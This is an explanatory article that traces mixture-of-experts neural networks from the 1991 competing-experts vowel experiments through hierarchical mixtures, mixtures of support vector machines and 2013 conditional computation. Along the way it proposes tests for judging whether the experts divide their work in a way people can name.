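# Mixture of experts from 1991 to today: from dividing a task among specialists to saving computation

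## What experts and routers are, and what a readable division of work would be

A mixture of experts is a neural network that contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a small network, called the router, that assigns each input to some of them. The design dates from 1991 and now underlies many of the largest language models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls it the dominant choice for scaling up such models. The name suggests that each expert has its own subject, such as chemistry or French. Good performance doesn't show whether a trained model divides its work this way, and answering that question requires some knowledge of what happens inside a layer.

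### Inside a layer

A neural network represents everything it processes as lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies the entries of a list by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The resulting list goes to the next layer. A large model has billions of weights, which start out random. The broader term "parameters" covers the weights and a few other adjustable numbers. During training, the network produces an output, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the desired one. Calculus is then used to find the direction in which a tiny change to each weight would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in that direction and repeats the process over a very large number of examples.

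For a language model the examples are stretches of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the task is to predict the next token. Each token enters the model as a vector, a list that may run to thousands of numbers. Most current models are transformers, which stack many blocks of the same design. A block has two parts. Attention lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors before it, so that the vector for "bank" can pick up something from "river" three words earlier. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately, using a few large tables of weights. Both parts compute an update, which the block adds to the vector it received:

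new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, call this running sum the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can estimate how much each component contributed to the final prediction.

A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network in a transformer block with several networks of the same shape but different weights, and puts a router in front of them. All tokens still share the attention part. Routing happens token by token, so in a sentence about diabetes the tokens for "insulin" and "the" may go to different experts. Tokens are routed again in every block that has experts, and expert 5 in the third block has no particular connection with expert 5 in the tenth.

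### One token, four experts

In this invented example, a layer has four experts, A to D, and uses top-2 routing, so only the two experts with the highest scores run. The token is a vector of just two numbers, (1, 0.5), to keep the arithmetic short. The router holds two weights for each expert, multiplies each by the matching number in the token, and adds the results to get the expert's score. Expert A has router weights (1, 2), so its score is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.

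| Expert | Router weights | Score | Gate value | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 2.0 | 0.73 | (0.4, −0.2) |
| B | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | not computed |
| C | (0, 2) | 1.0 | 0.27 | (−0.6, 1.0) |
| D | (−1, 0) | −1.0 | 0 | not computed |

The router selects experts A and C. A function called softmax turns their scores into positive shares that add up to 1. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each result by their total, which gives gate values of 0.73 and 0.27. The layer's output is the weighted sum 0.73 × (0.4, −0.2) + 0.27 × (−0.6, 1.0), or about (0.13, 0.12). The block adds this to the vector that came in, so the token's new vector is (1.13, 0.62). A real model would also rescale the vector along the way.

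Designs differ in when they apply softmax, which affects the gate values. The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the order followed above, in which the layer picks the top experts and then applies softmax to their scores alone. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes a layer that applies softmax to all the scores before picking. In the example, A and C would still be picked, but with gate values of 0.61 and 0.22. These sum to 0.83 rather than 1, so the layer's update is proportionally smaller.

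Training sends the prediction error back along the same path. B and D didn't process this token, so their weights don't change. A and C adjust, and A adjusts more strongly because its gate value is larger. The router adjusts too, since the gate values multiply the outputs and therefore affect the loss. If A's output helped more than C's, A's score for similar vectors goes up, A receives more tokens of that kind, and it gets better at them. This feedback loop makes the experts more different from one another. Without correction, it can also send nearly every token to a few experts and leave the rest untrained, which is called expert collapse. Most training recipes therefore include some form of load balancing to spread tokens more evenly across the experts.

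### Two reasons to split a network

Mixture of experts was originally meant to reduce interference between subtasks. When one network is trained on several subtasks, a weight change that helps with one can spoil another, so learning is slow and the network generalizes badly. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) proposed using separate expert networks and a gating network, as the router was then called, that assigns each training case to one or a few of them. When the output is wrong, training changes the weights of the experts responsible and not those of the others. Jacobs and colleagues tested this on a small vowel-recognition task. The method did not save computation during training, because the error formula in their simulations needs every expert's output on every case.

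Designers today use experts to increase a model's capacity, the amount it can store. Suppose each expert in the worked example had a million weights. The layer would hold four million and use two million per token. With 64 experts instead of four, it would hold 64 million and still use two million, though the router would need a little more computation. Skipping parts of a network depending on the input is called conditional computation, and it is why descriptions of these models give two sizes. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model that researchers often study, has about seven billion parameters in total and about one billion active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. Models that skip experts are usually called sparse, while dense models use all their parameters every time. Lasy and colleagues cite a range of 2 to 15 percent of parameters active per input across sparse models.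 Skipping experts saves only arithmetic, since the unused experts still have to be kept in memory somewhere.

To reduce interference, the work has to be split where subtasks conflict, and a person may well recognize those divisions. To add capacity, different tokens only need to use different weights in a way that improves predictions, so a split that looks arbitrary to a person might work. Writers often conflate the two purposes. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), for example, cites both the 1991 paper and a 2017 paper for the idea of routing inputs to specialized experts "to reduce computation", though that was the aim of only the 2017 paper.

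The change of purpose took about a quarter of a century after the 1991 paper. In 2013 researchers put mixtures of experts inside the layers of deep networks, but every expert still ran. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published a layer that ran only the top-scoring experts. GShard, a translation model with 600 billion parameters, brought the method to transformers at large scale in 2020. Switch Transformer and GLaM applied it to language modeling in 2021 and 2022, with one or two experts per token. Mixtral, an openly released model with eight experts per layer, appeared in December 2023. Zhang and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Llama 4 among the models that followed by 2025. In May 2026 Herbst and colleagues described the design as dominant.

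### Why people expect readable experts

People expect each expert to have a readable specialty partly because of the word "expert". Jacobs and colleagues put it in quotation marks when they introduced it, but later writers mostly dropped them, and a reader who hears that a model contains experts will naturally ask what each one is an expert in. There is also a technical argument, from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022). A neuron, one number in a network's hidden layers, often responds to several unrelated things. The paper attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. This can work if each feature is rare enough that two of them are seldom active at once. In a dense model every neuron uses computation on every token, so packing several rare features into one neuron saves computation. A mixture of experts runs only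 some of its experts on each token. Neurons for German need not run on French text, so giving a rare feature its own neuron adds little computation. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected less superposition in such models, though they offered them as an illustration and did not claim that they were the right approach. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from neurons to whole experts, suggesting that with enough experts, and few enough of them active, each one "may become individually interpretable". *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) suggests a different reason for interest. It proposes that very capable AI could take the form of many services with tasks bounded in scope and duration, instead of a single agent with open-ended goals. If experts were like such services, an auditor could examine them one at a time.

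None of this implies that experts will match tasks. The superposition argument concerns the neurons inside an expert, and even if each neuron had a single purpose, those purposes could be unrelated. Sharkey and colleagues themselves warn, about another technique, that sparsity can fail as a proxy for interpretability when training optimizes hard for it. Drexler's services fit even less well. He writes in a section heading that structure arises from "composing components, not partitioning unitary systems", whereas a mixture of experts is a partition of one system that developers usually train as a whole. The training objective also rewards good prediction and, usually, balanced use of the experts, but not readability. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes standard routing as typically optimized for load balancing and not for meaning.

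### Specialization and legible task division

Much of the disagreement over what experts do comes from using "specialization" to mean two things. From here on, specialization means any systematic difference in the inputs that experts receive or in the work they do, whether or not anyone can describe it. Even a router with random weights would produce specialization in this sense, because it would tend to send similar vectors to the same expert. A legible task division is a much narrower kind of specialization, one that people can name, that matches a recognizable task, and that holds up when someone removes experts or retrains the model.

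Lasy and colleagues use a counting argument to show how experts could be specialized without being easy to describe. Layers typically have between 8 and 128 experts, while text contains far more fine-grained categories, such as particular topics, grammatical constructions or patterns of reasoning, so each expert must handle many of them. If an expert's categories are related, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, it has a domain with a short name. If they are unrelated, the expert is just as specialized, but describing it accurately takes a long list.

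Four tests separate the cases. They are the working tests of this reference and not a standard that the field has agreed on.

The *prediction test* checks whether a short description of an expert predicts which inputs reach it. Researchers can run it with language models. Herbst and colleagues gave one model 20 text passages in which an expert had made its largest contributions and had it write a one-sentence label. A second model then judged which of 20 further passages fitted the label. The expert was active in ten of them, and other experts in the same layer were active in the other ten. The usual score is F1, which combines the share of selected passages that are correct with the share of correct passages that were selected, and has a maximum of 1. On an evenly split set, a judge that accepted every passage would score 0.67, so a middling F1 is weak evidence that a label is accurate.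 A label written from the passages where an expert contributes most may also fit only a small part of the inputs the expert usually receives.

A description can predict well and still fail the *recognition test*, which requires it to name something people would recognize as a task. "Closing brackets in LaTeX" (a typesetting language) and "patent law" both pass. A formula over the router's inputs fails even if it is accurate, as does a list of twenty unrelated topics. The test involves judgment, because nobody can say exactly how many loosely related items a description may contain before it stops naming a task.

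The *removal test* examines what an expert does, which its inputs alone cannot settle. Herbst and colleagues point out that selection gives an expert only the opportunity to process a token, and its output may be close to zero. The experimenter therefore removes the expert and measures how much performance drops. If the division is legible, performance should drop on the named task and hardly anywhere else. The method of removal matters because setting the expert's output to zero leaves a gap in the sum, whereas barring the router from choosing it sends the tokens to the next-best expert, which may handle them well. A weaker substitute is attribution, which estimates how much the expert's output raised the score of the predicted word. This shows that the expert contributed, but not whether the rest of the model could have predicted the word without it. Herbst and colleagues rely on attribution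 in their own study and recommend removal experiments as a further check on labels like theirs.

The last test, the *recurrence test*, checks whether the same division of work returns when the model is trained again from different random starting weights. Experts are numbered arbitrarily, so researchers must first match each expert in one run with its closest counterpart in the other, for example by the tokens they share, and then measure how well they agree. If the division changes from run to run, a description of the experts applies only to one trained copy, and anyone who relied on it for auditing would have to start over with the next.

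Passing some of these tests does not guarantee passing the rest. For example, an engineer could hard-wire one block so that German text always goes to expert 1 and French text to expert 2. This division would automatically pass the prediction and recognition tests, and the routing would be the same in every training run because the engineer fixed it. But deleting expert 1 might barely affect the model's German if most of what it knows about the language is stored in the attention parts and the other blocks.

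## Small simulations of competing experts, 1990 to 1994

An engineer who knows the subtasks beforehand can give each one to its own expert and train the experts separately, as Hampshire and Waibel did in a 1989 pattern-recognition system. It is harder to build a system that learns how to divide the task using only inputs and correct answers. Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan at MIT worked on this problem with Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. Jacobs and Hinton had presented the idea at a summer school in Pittsburgh in 1988.

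Separate experts prevent interference between subtasks only if correcting one expert does not change the others. This depends on the error formula, and Jacobs and colleagues argued that the formula in earlier systems tended to spread corrections across experts.

### From cooperation to competition

In a simple example, two experts, A and B, receive a case whose correct answer is 5. A answers 6.2 and B answers 3, so A is off by 1.2 and B by 2. The router is still untrained and gives each a gate value of 0.5.

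The earlier systems blended the answers and scored the blend:

blended error = ‖d − Σ pᵢoᵢ‖²

Here d is the desired output, oᵢ is the output of expert i, and pᵢ is its gate value. Σ adds up over all experts, and the double bars give the length of a vector, which for single numbers is just the size of the difference. The blend is 0.5 × 6.2 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.6, which is 0.4 too low, so gradient descent pushes both experts upwards. That helps B, but A already answers too high and now moves further from the truth. Under this formula A's job is to cancel whatever error the others leave. If B's answer rose to 4.4, the blend would be 5.3 and A would have to move down instead. Every change in one expert changes what the others should do, and training tends to end with many experts at work on each case. Jacobs had earlier added penalty terms to discourage this. The 1991 paper changed the formula:

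selection error = Σ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖²

The formula gives the average error if the router picks a single expert at random, using the gate values as probabilities. In the example it is 0.5 × 1.44 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.72. Each expert now has to produce the whole answer, so A moves down and B moves up, whatever the other does. The router raises the gate value of any expert whose error is below the weighted average, as A's 1.44 is, and lowers it for any expert whose error is above. B can still affect how strongly A learns from a case, because the two share the router's weighting.

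The selection error has a weakness early in training. The push on an expert's output is 2pᵢ times its distance from the target, which makes 1.2 for A and 2.0 for B. The expert that fits the case worse learns more from it, which is an odd way to encourage specialization. Jacobs and colleagues got better results with a formula that takes account of how well each expert does relative to the rest:

likelihood error = −log Σ pᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²)

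exp(x) means *e* raised to the power x. The formula treats each expert's answer as the centre of a bell curve, mixes the curves in the proportions the router gives, and measures how improbable the correct answer is under that mixture. The push on an expert is now its distance from the target times its responsibility, which is its share of the sum inside the logarithm. The gate values are equal and cancel, leaving exp(−0.72) = 0.487 for A and exp(−2) = 0.135 for B. A's responsibility is therefore 0.487 / (0.487 + 0.135) = 0.78, and B's is 0.22.

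| Error formula | Push on A (off by 1.2) | Push on B (off by 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | 0.4, away from the target | 0.4, towards the target |
| Selection | 1.2, towards the target | 2.0, towards the target |
| Likelihood | 0.94, towards the target | 0.44, towards the target |

A small initial advantage therefore grows, through the same feedback loop as in today's layers. But the reversal depends on the experts being far off. Jacobs and colleagues state it for equal gate values and distances above 1. If A and B were off by 0.2 and 0.8, A would still have the larger responsibility but would get the smaller push, about 0.11 compared with 0.34 for B, because A's error would already be small.

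The router also learns from responsibilities. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, show that gradient training moves the gate values towards them, so on inputs like this one A's gate value would rise from 0.5 towards 0.78. Responsibilities depend on the correct answer, but the router must compute its gate values from the input alone. Hinton's lecture notes, *Mixtures of Experts*, contrast dividing cases by their inputs with dividing them by the relationship between input and output. Competition among experts leads to the second kind of division, since an expert wins a case by predicting the answer well. The router can reproduce the resulting groups only if something in its input distinguishes them.

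### Four vowels

Jacobs and colleagues tried the likelihood error on recordings that Peterson and Barney had published in 1952. Seventy-five men, women and children had each said words that begin with *h* and end with *d*. The researchers kept the vowels in "heed", "hid", "hod" and "had", and described each utterance by the frequencies of its first two formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that largely determine which vowel a listener hears. On a chart with one formant on each axis, "heed" overlaps with "hid" and "hod" overlaps with "had", while the two pairs lie well apart.

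Each expert could draw only one straight line across this chart. The researchers compared mixtures of four or eight such experts with ordinary networks that had a single hidden layer of 6 or 12 units and roughly the same number of parameters. They trained on 50 speakers, tested on the other 25, and ran each model 25 times. They stopped training when the average squared error on the training set reached 0.08, and they measured speed by how many epochs, or passes through the training set, this took.

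| System | Correct on training set | Correct on test set | Average epochs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 experts | 88% | 90% | 1,124 | 23 |
| 8 experts | 88% | 90% | 1,083 | 12 |
| Network, 6 hidden units | 88% | 90% | 2,209 | 83 |
| Network, 12 hidden units | 88% | 90% | 2,435 | 124 |

The experts learned in about half as many epochs as the ordinary networks but were no more accurate. Jacobs and colleagues attribute the experts' "excellent generalization performance" to the small number of parameters in each one, but the ordinary networks generalized just as well. They explain the identical scores by the data, in which small shifts in the boundaries don't change which examples the systems get wrong.

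The speed advantage may also depend on the set-up. The researchers trained each system by plain gradient descent, with a fixed step size chosen after a limited search. *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, an unreviewed re-implementation, did not reproduce the gain. Over five runs, its ordinary network took an average of about 12 epochs to reach 90 percent accuracy, and its mixture of four experts took about 22. It isn't a strict replication, because it used "hud" in place of "had", updated the weights after small batches and measured speed by accuracy instead of squared error. It attributes the discrepancy to a richer input in the original experiment, but that can't be right, because the 1991 experiment used the same two formants.

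At the start of training, the router gave all the experts equal gate values on every case. Each expert therefore received errors from all four vowels, and they all moved towards the line that a single expert would learn if it had to handle every case. Then one or more experts happened to receive slightly more error from one pair of vowels than from the other. Their lines began to turn towards that pair, the router sent them more of it, and their lines diverged from the others'. In one run with eight experts, expert 5 learned to separate "heed" from "hid", while experts 4 and 6 both learned to separate "hod" from "had". The best boundary between "hod" and "had" is slightly curved, and those two experts each approximated part of it with a straight line.

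The other five experts in that run did nothing. In every simulation, whether with four experts or eight, all but two or three experts had gate values of practically zero on every case. Jacobs and colleagues call this outcome typical and remark that the system tends to use as few experts as it can. They do not treat it as a fault, although designers of large models later saw idle experts as a defect. In the re-implementation, two of the four experts were also idle, and the other two divided the front vowels from the back vowels.

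By the tests set out earlier, this division is very legible. "Tells 'heed' from 'hid'" is a short description that predicts which inputs reach expert 5, and it is recognizable as a task. Every run ended with two or three active experts, though the paper gives no measure of how closely their boundaries agreed between runs. Nobody removed an expert, but the result is fairly predictable because each expert produces the entire answer, with no attention layers or further blocks to make up for a loss. Without expert 5, "heed" and "hid" would go to an expert for other vowels or to an idle one.

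### Ten vowels, and what the router could see

In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) moved on to ten vowels from the same 75 speakers, with 1,494 utterances in all. The vowels overlap heavily on the chart, partly because men, women and children produce different formants when they say the same word. Information about the speaker therefore helps, and Nowlan and Hinton varied what they gave the systems. In some experiments they supplied the speaker's identity. In others they supplied the speaker's category (man, woman or child), the lowest and highest formant frequencies in that speaker's recordings, or both the category and the frequencies.

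An ordinary network received all of this information along with the formants. In the mixtures, the experts received only the formants, and only the router received the facts about the speaker. When there were no such facts, the router received the formants too. The table gives the percentage of errors after training on all the speakers, and the percentage on speakers whom Nowlan and Hinton held back from training.

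| Information besides the formants | Mixture, training data | Ordinary network, training data | Mixture, new speakers | Ordinary network, new speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 21.8 | 15.1 | 23.3 |
| Speaker identity | 4.6 | 6.2 | 6.4 | no result |
| Man, woman or child | 13.0 | 15.4 | 13.5 | 18.4 |
| Formant range | 11.6 | 13.5 | 12.8 | 16.2 |
| Category and range | 5.6 | 13.1 | 6.2 | 16.1 |

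This time the mixtures were more accurate in every comparison. In the four conditions where both systems were tested on new speakers, the ordinary network made more errors on its own training data than the mixture made on the new speakers. The gap therefore isn't explained by overfitting, where a network memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. The comparison with the largest gap, 5.6 against 13.1 percent, tests a training method as well as an architecture, because Nowlan and Hinton trained that mixture in stages. They first obtained three experts using only the speaker's category, then copied them and let the copies specialize further once the router also received the formant range. They tried a variety of techniques on the ordinary network, but its less modular structure made an equivalent procedure difficult.

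A new speaker's identity helps only if the system can relate that speaker to those in the training set. Nowlan and Hinton used one utterance of each of three vowels to choose an expert for the new speaker, then tested that expert on the speaker's other 17 utterances. This procedure gave the 6.4 percent error rate in the table. Methods adapted to each speaker had reached about 2.5 percent at best on these recordings.

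Many experts again went unused, and Nowlan and Hinton saw this as an advantage of the method. One mixture began with almost 3,600 parameters, compared with slightly more than 1,200 in the ordinary network. By the end of training, very often less than half of the original parameters were still in effective use, because a large share of the experts had negligible gate values. Nowlan and Hinton describe this as pruning and give it as part of the reason the mixtures generalized so well.

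The experts' specialties depended on the router's input. When the router received only formants, the experts divided the vowels by tongue position. The four front vowels went to a single expert in every simulation, even though the mixture had 20 experts for ten vowels, enough to give every vowel its own. The low back vowels tended to stay together, as did the high back vowels, but several experts shared each of these groups, and not always in the same way. Only part of the division therefore passed the recurrence test.

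When the router saw the speaker's identity, the experts divided the speakers instead, roughly into men, women and children. They couldn't have done otherwise, since this router had no information about which vowel it was dealing with and had to give the same gate values to everything a person said. Which speakers it grouped together was up to training. Nowlan and Hinton report one typical grouping in percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of people:

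| Expert | Men | Women | Children | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 27 | 5 | 0 | 32 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 13 |
| 9 | 0 | 8 | 13 | 21 |

Expert 5 looks like the expert for men because it handled 84.4 percent of them, but it also handled 17.8 percent of the women. As a label for expert 5, "men" has an F1 score of 0.84. "Children" scores 0.72 for expert 9, which also handled eight women, and "women" scores only 0.59 for expert 8, because most of the women went to other experts. Four of the ten experts were not the first choice for any speaker.

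Training rewarded the mixture for grouping speakers whose vowels one expert could classify together, whether or not the groups matched the labels "man", "woman" and "child". A woman whose formants resemble those of most men might well belong with expert 5. The eight women who share an expert with 13 children are therefore exceptions only to the labels, which probably approximate the acoustic similarity the experts used.

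### Tasks with a known division

Jacobs and Jordan chose a task that divides obviously into two parts. A simulated retina shows one of nine objects at one of nine places, and the network has to report either what the object is or where it is. Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn had used this task in 1989 to study why the brain processes the identity and the location of an object in separate regions. Jacobs, Jordan and Andrew Barto first applied an earlier version of the competing networks to it, and Jacobs and Jordan then repeated the study with the likelihood error.

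Jacobs and Jordan used three unequal experts, with 36, 18 and no hidden units. An expert without hidden units can compute only a weighted sum of the pixels for each answer, which is enough for the "where" task on these images. They report that a large expert always learned "what" and the expert without hidden units always learned "where", an arrangement they had considered possibly the best. They don't say how many runs this result is based on. One large expert could instead have learned both tasks, or the two large experts could have learned one each.

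The result is a clean division into named tasks, but the router received only a label for the current task, not the image, so it could distinguish only between "what" and "where". Training determined whether to use separate experts and which expert suited each task, after the researchers had already set the boundary between the tasks.

In a second experiment in the same paper, a simulated arm with two joints had to follow a path while carrying payloads of different mass. The router received an arbitrary name for each payload, such as "payload A", but not its mass. Six experts received the state of the arm and the acceleration it needed. The system learned much faster than a single network. After training, different experts handled light, medium and heavy payloads because objects of similar mass require similar control, much as speakers with similar vowels had ended up with the same expert.

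### Trees of experts

All of these systems made a single choice among experts. Jordan and Jacobs (1991), in *Hierarchies of adaptive experts*, arranged the choices in a tree, which splits the space of possible inputs into regions and then splits those regions again. *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1994), first circulated as an MIT memo in August 1993, gives the fullest account. The tree has a router at every fork and an expert at the end of every branch. Each expert is very simple; to predict a number, it just computes a weighted sum of the inputs. The routers blend the experts' outputs at each fork on the way back up to the root.

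At a fork with two branches, the gate value of the left branch is

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v₁ − v₂) · x))

where x is the input and v₁ and v₂ are the router's weights for the two branches. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The formula describes a flat boundary through the input space. On the boundary both branches count equally, and further away one of them dominates. If the two sets of weights differ greatly, the switch is abrupt; if they differ little, the branches overlap over a wide zone; and if they are identical, both count equally everywhere and there is no split.

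Jordan and Jacobs wanted the experts' regions to overlap for a statistical reason. Dividing the data leaves each expert with fewer examples, which makes its estimates less reliable. An expert that fits a line, for example, estimates the slope more accurately from widely spread points, but a sharp boundary excludes the distant ones. Soft boundaries let an expert also learn from its neighbours' examples. Blending the outputs doesn't bring back the cooperation of the earlier systems, because training still uses a likelihood formula that scores each expert's own prediction. Training for mixture layers in deep networks later returned to scoring the blended output.

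The paper also replaced gradient descent with expectation-maximization, or EM. The training data doesn't record which expert should handle each example, so EM estimates this. Training would be easy with such a record, because each expert could fit its own examples and each router could learn to predict the recorded choices. EM instead alternates between two steps. It first uses the current weights to compute each expert's responsibility for each example. It then refits every expert, weighting each example by that responsibility, and refits the routers to predict the responsibilities. An exact EM step never makes the training data less probable under the model.

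Jordan and Jacobs tested the method on a simulated robot arm with four joints. The system had to predict the acceleration of each joint from twelve numbers (the four joints' positions, speeds and turning forces). They used 15,000 examples for training and 5,000 for testing, and compared a tree of 16 experts and 15 routers with an ordinary network with 60 hidden units and about the same number of parameters. The error is measured relative to always guessing the average, which would score 1.

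| System | Relative error | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Single linear model | 0.31 | 1 |
| Ordinary network | 0.09 | 5,500 |
| Tree of experts, EM | 0.10 | 35 |
| Tree of experts, faster approximation to EM | 0.12 | 39 |

The ordinary network was slightly more accurate, but its averages leave out five of its ten runs, which never reached a reasonable error, while all the runs with experts did. Jordan and Jacobs warn against reading much into the differences in error but consider the difference in speed more definitive. An epoch of EM takes more computation than an epoch of gradient descent, since it solves a regression problem for every expert, but EM needed fewer epochs by a factor of more than a hundred, which should offset the extra computation.

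Much of the gain probably comes from EM and not from the division into experts. In a talk also called *Hierarchical mixtures of experts and the EM algorithm*, Jordan (1994) said that the earlier mixtures, which used gradient training, had found reasonable solutions but had not converged significantly faster than the gradient-based alternative. This is hard to reconcile with the halved training time on four vowels and is another reason not to generalize from that result.

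Before training, the responsibilities at each fork of the tree were close to 0.5 for most examples. Over about 30 epochs they moved towards 0 or 1, and the forks near the root tended to settle before those further out. A router near the root could "pinch off" a branch by giving it almost no weight, which made every parameter in that branch useless. Jordan and Jacobs mention this only to explain why counting parameters is a poor way to compare architectures.

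The regions of such a tree are harder to name than groups of vowels. Each boundary is set by a weighted sum of twelve positions, speeds and forces, and an expert deep in the tree handles inputs that fall on a particular side of each of four boundaries. The formulas predict exactly which expert will dominate for any input, so the division passes the prediction test. But it probably fails the recognition test, because few of the regions are likely to match anything an engineer would call a task.

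### The reach of small tasks

These experiments show that competing experts can divide a task into parts that people can name, without anyone labelling those parts. The payloads are the clearest example. The experiments give little evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers mostly picked tasks whose parts already had names. Linguists had sorted vowels by tongue position long before 1991, so Nowlan and Hinton already had a description that fit when they looked at which vowels went together. The robot arm with four joints had no such ready-made description.

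It also helped that the only inputs were two formants, because Jacobs and colleagues could draw every expert's boundary on one chart and watch it move from epoch to epoch. A language model's router works in far too many dimensions for such a chart. Jordan and Jacobs warned that dividing data is especially problematic in spaces with many dimensions, where examples become very sparse.

The early mixtures also had more experts than they needed. One had eight experts for two pairs of vowels, so the extra experts could go unused without reducing accuracy. By the counting argument of Lasy and colleagues, a language model has fewer experts than it needs, even if its experts compete exactly as they did in 1991. In several of the early studies, the researchers also chose the router's input, a task label in one case and a speaker's identity in another, and this determined how the work could be divided.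 The router inside a transformer receives a vector that the model has computed, which mixes information about the topic, the grammar and the word itself, and nobody has chosen which of these the router should use.

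## From a whole model to a cheap layer, 2013 to 2017

The mixtures of the early 1990s ran every expert on every training case, so adding experts slowed each pass through the data, though this hardly mattered with data from 75 speakers. Around 2000, researchers with hundreds of thousands of examples started using experts to shorten training. From 2013, others hoped to use them to enlarge a network without increasing the computation needed to run it.

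### Less data for each expert

*Scaling Large Learning Problems with Hard Parallel Mixtures* (Collobert, Bengio and Bengio, 2003) used support vector machines as experts. The training time of a support vector machine grows at least with the square of the number of examples, so doubling the data makes training take at least four times as long. Splitting 100,000 examples among 50 experts leaves each with 2,000, which reduces the work from 100,000² units to 50 × 2,000², a fiftieth as much.

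The split starts out random and improves over several rounds. In each round, the experts first train separately on their own subsets. The router, an ordinary neural network, then learns to weight their answers so that the weighted sum is close to the correct labels. Each example then moves to the expert with the highest gate value for it, or to the next one down if that expert already has its full share. The mixture is "hard" because each example trains exactly one expert per round, whereas in a "soft" mixture like the one from 1991, each example trains all the experts to some degree.

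On a public dataset called Forest, the task was to tell the most common of seven classes from the other six. After five rounds, the mixture got 9.3 percent of the test examples wrong, compared with 16.8 percent for a single support vector machine. Training on one computer took 119 minutes for the mixture and 1,616 for the single support vector machine. A mixture that gave its 50 experts equal weight on every example got 20.3 percent wrong, so dividing the data was not enough. The gain in accuracy didn't carry over to a second task, detecting silence in speech recordings. Collobert and his co-authors had reported in *A Parallel Mixture of SVMs for Very Large Scale Problems* that the mixture trained about eight times as fast on this task as a single support vector machine but had almost the same error rate (7.3 against 7.6 percent).

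All of this saving came during training. To classify a new example, the system still ran every expert and mixed the answers.

### Conditional computation

Ten years later one of these researchers, Yoshua Bengio, turned to the amount of computation needed to run a model. Larger networks kept working better, and in *Deep Learning of Representations* Bengio (2013) expected that tasks such as understanding language would need far more parameters than any existing model had. In an ordinary network every extra weight adds a multiplication for every input. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions, needs much less computation for its size. A balanced tree with 1,024 possible end points uses only ten questions for each input and skips the rest of its branches.

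Bengio proposed giving deep networks the same advantage by computing only part of the network for each example, and called the idea conditional computation. He started from dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen hidden units, often half of them, on each example. He suggested learning which units to switch off instead. Some units would act as gates, whose outputs multiply the outputs of other units. When a gate is exactly zero, the network can skip the units it multiplies. Language models already did something similar in their first layer, which stores a vector for every word in the vocabulary but uses only those for the words in the input. Bengio asked how to do this in the rest of the model.

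Bengio wanted gates that could open independently, rather than exclude one another as the branches of a tree or the experts of a hard mixture do. Ten independent gates have 1,024 possible configurations, compared with ten if only one gate can be open at a time. Each part of the network can take part in many of these configurations. Trees generalize poorly because what they learn in one branch doesn't help in another, and Bengio hoped that overlapping combinations would avoid this. He also warned that rarely used parameters need more data before they are well tuned.

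Training the gates is harder in the middle of a network than at its output. At the output, one can try every expert on an example, see which has the smallest error, and train the router to select it. In the middle, the effect of opening one gate depends on all the others, and there are too many configurations to try. Bengio suggested making the choice partly random, so that the network sometimes tries configurations the gates would not normally select.

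In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), Bengio, Léonard and Courville tried this on images of handwritten digits. Their network had 2,000 hidden units, each with its own gate, and training kept about 10 percent of the gates open on average. Four ways of training the gates gave test errors between 1.39 and 1.96 percent, while three simpler systems had errors between 1.60 and 1.92 percent. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the expected saving in computation was possible without much loss of accuracy. At the sizes they used, though, the saving would have been modest. Computing all 2,000 units takes about 1.57 million multiplications per image. Computing the gates, which determine which units to skip, takes 1.11 million, and the roughly 200 open units add another 0.16 million, for a total of about 1.27 million.

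The paper calls its gated units "experts", but each is a single hidden unit, not a sub-network. Other researchers also worked at this fine scale. Davis and Arel, in *Low-Rank Approximations for Conditional Feedforward Computation in Deep Neural Networks* (2013), used a quick calculation to predict which units would output zero, so that a network could skip them. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues, in *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (2015), gave the example of a picture of a car, which a network should be able to process with only its vehicle-detecting units. The units in that example have a recognizable function, but skipping a unit saves just as much computation when nobody can describe what it does.

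### Where the digit is, and which digit it is

The first researchers to build mixtures of experts into the layers of a deep network were Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013), in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*. They stacked two mixtures, each with its own router, and put a final layer on top to name the digit. Each mixture computes

z = Σ gᵢ(x) fᵢ(x)

where x is the vector coming in, fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is its gate value. The second mixture takes the z of the first as its input. With four experts in each layer there are 16 possible pairings, so eight experts can act somewhat like 16.

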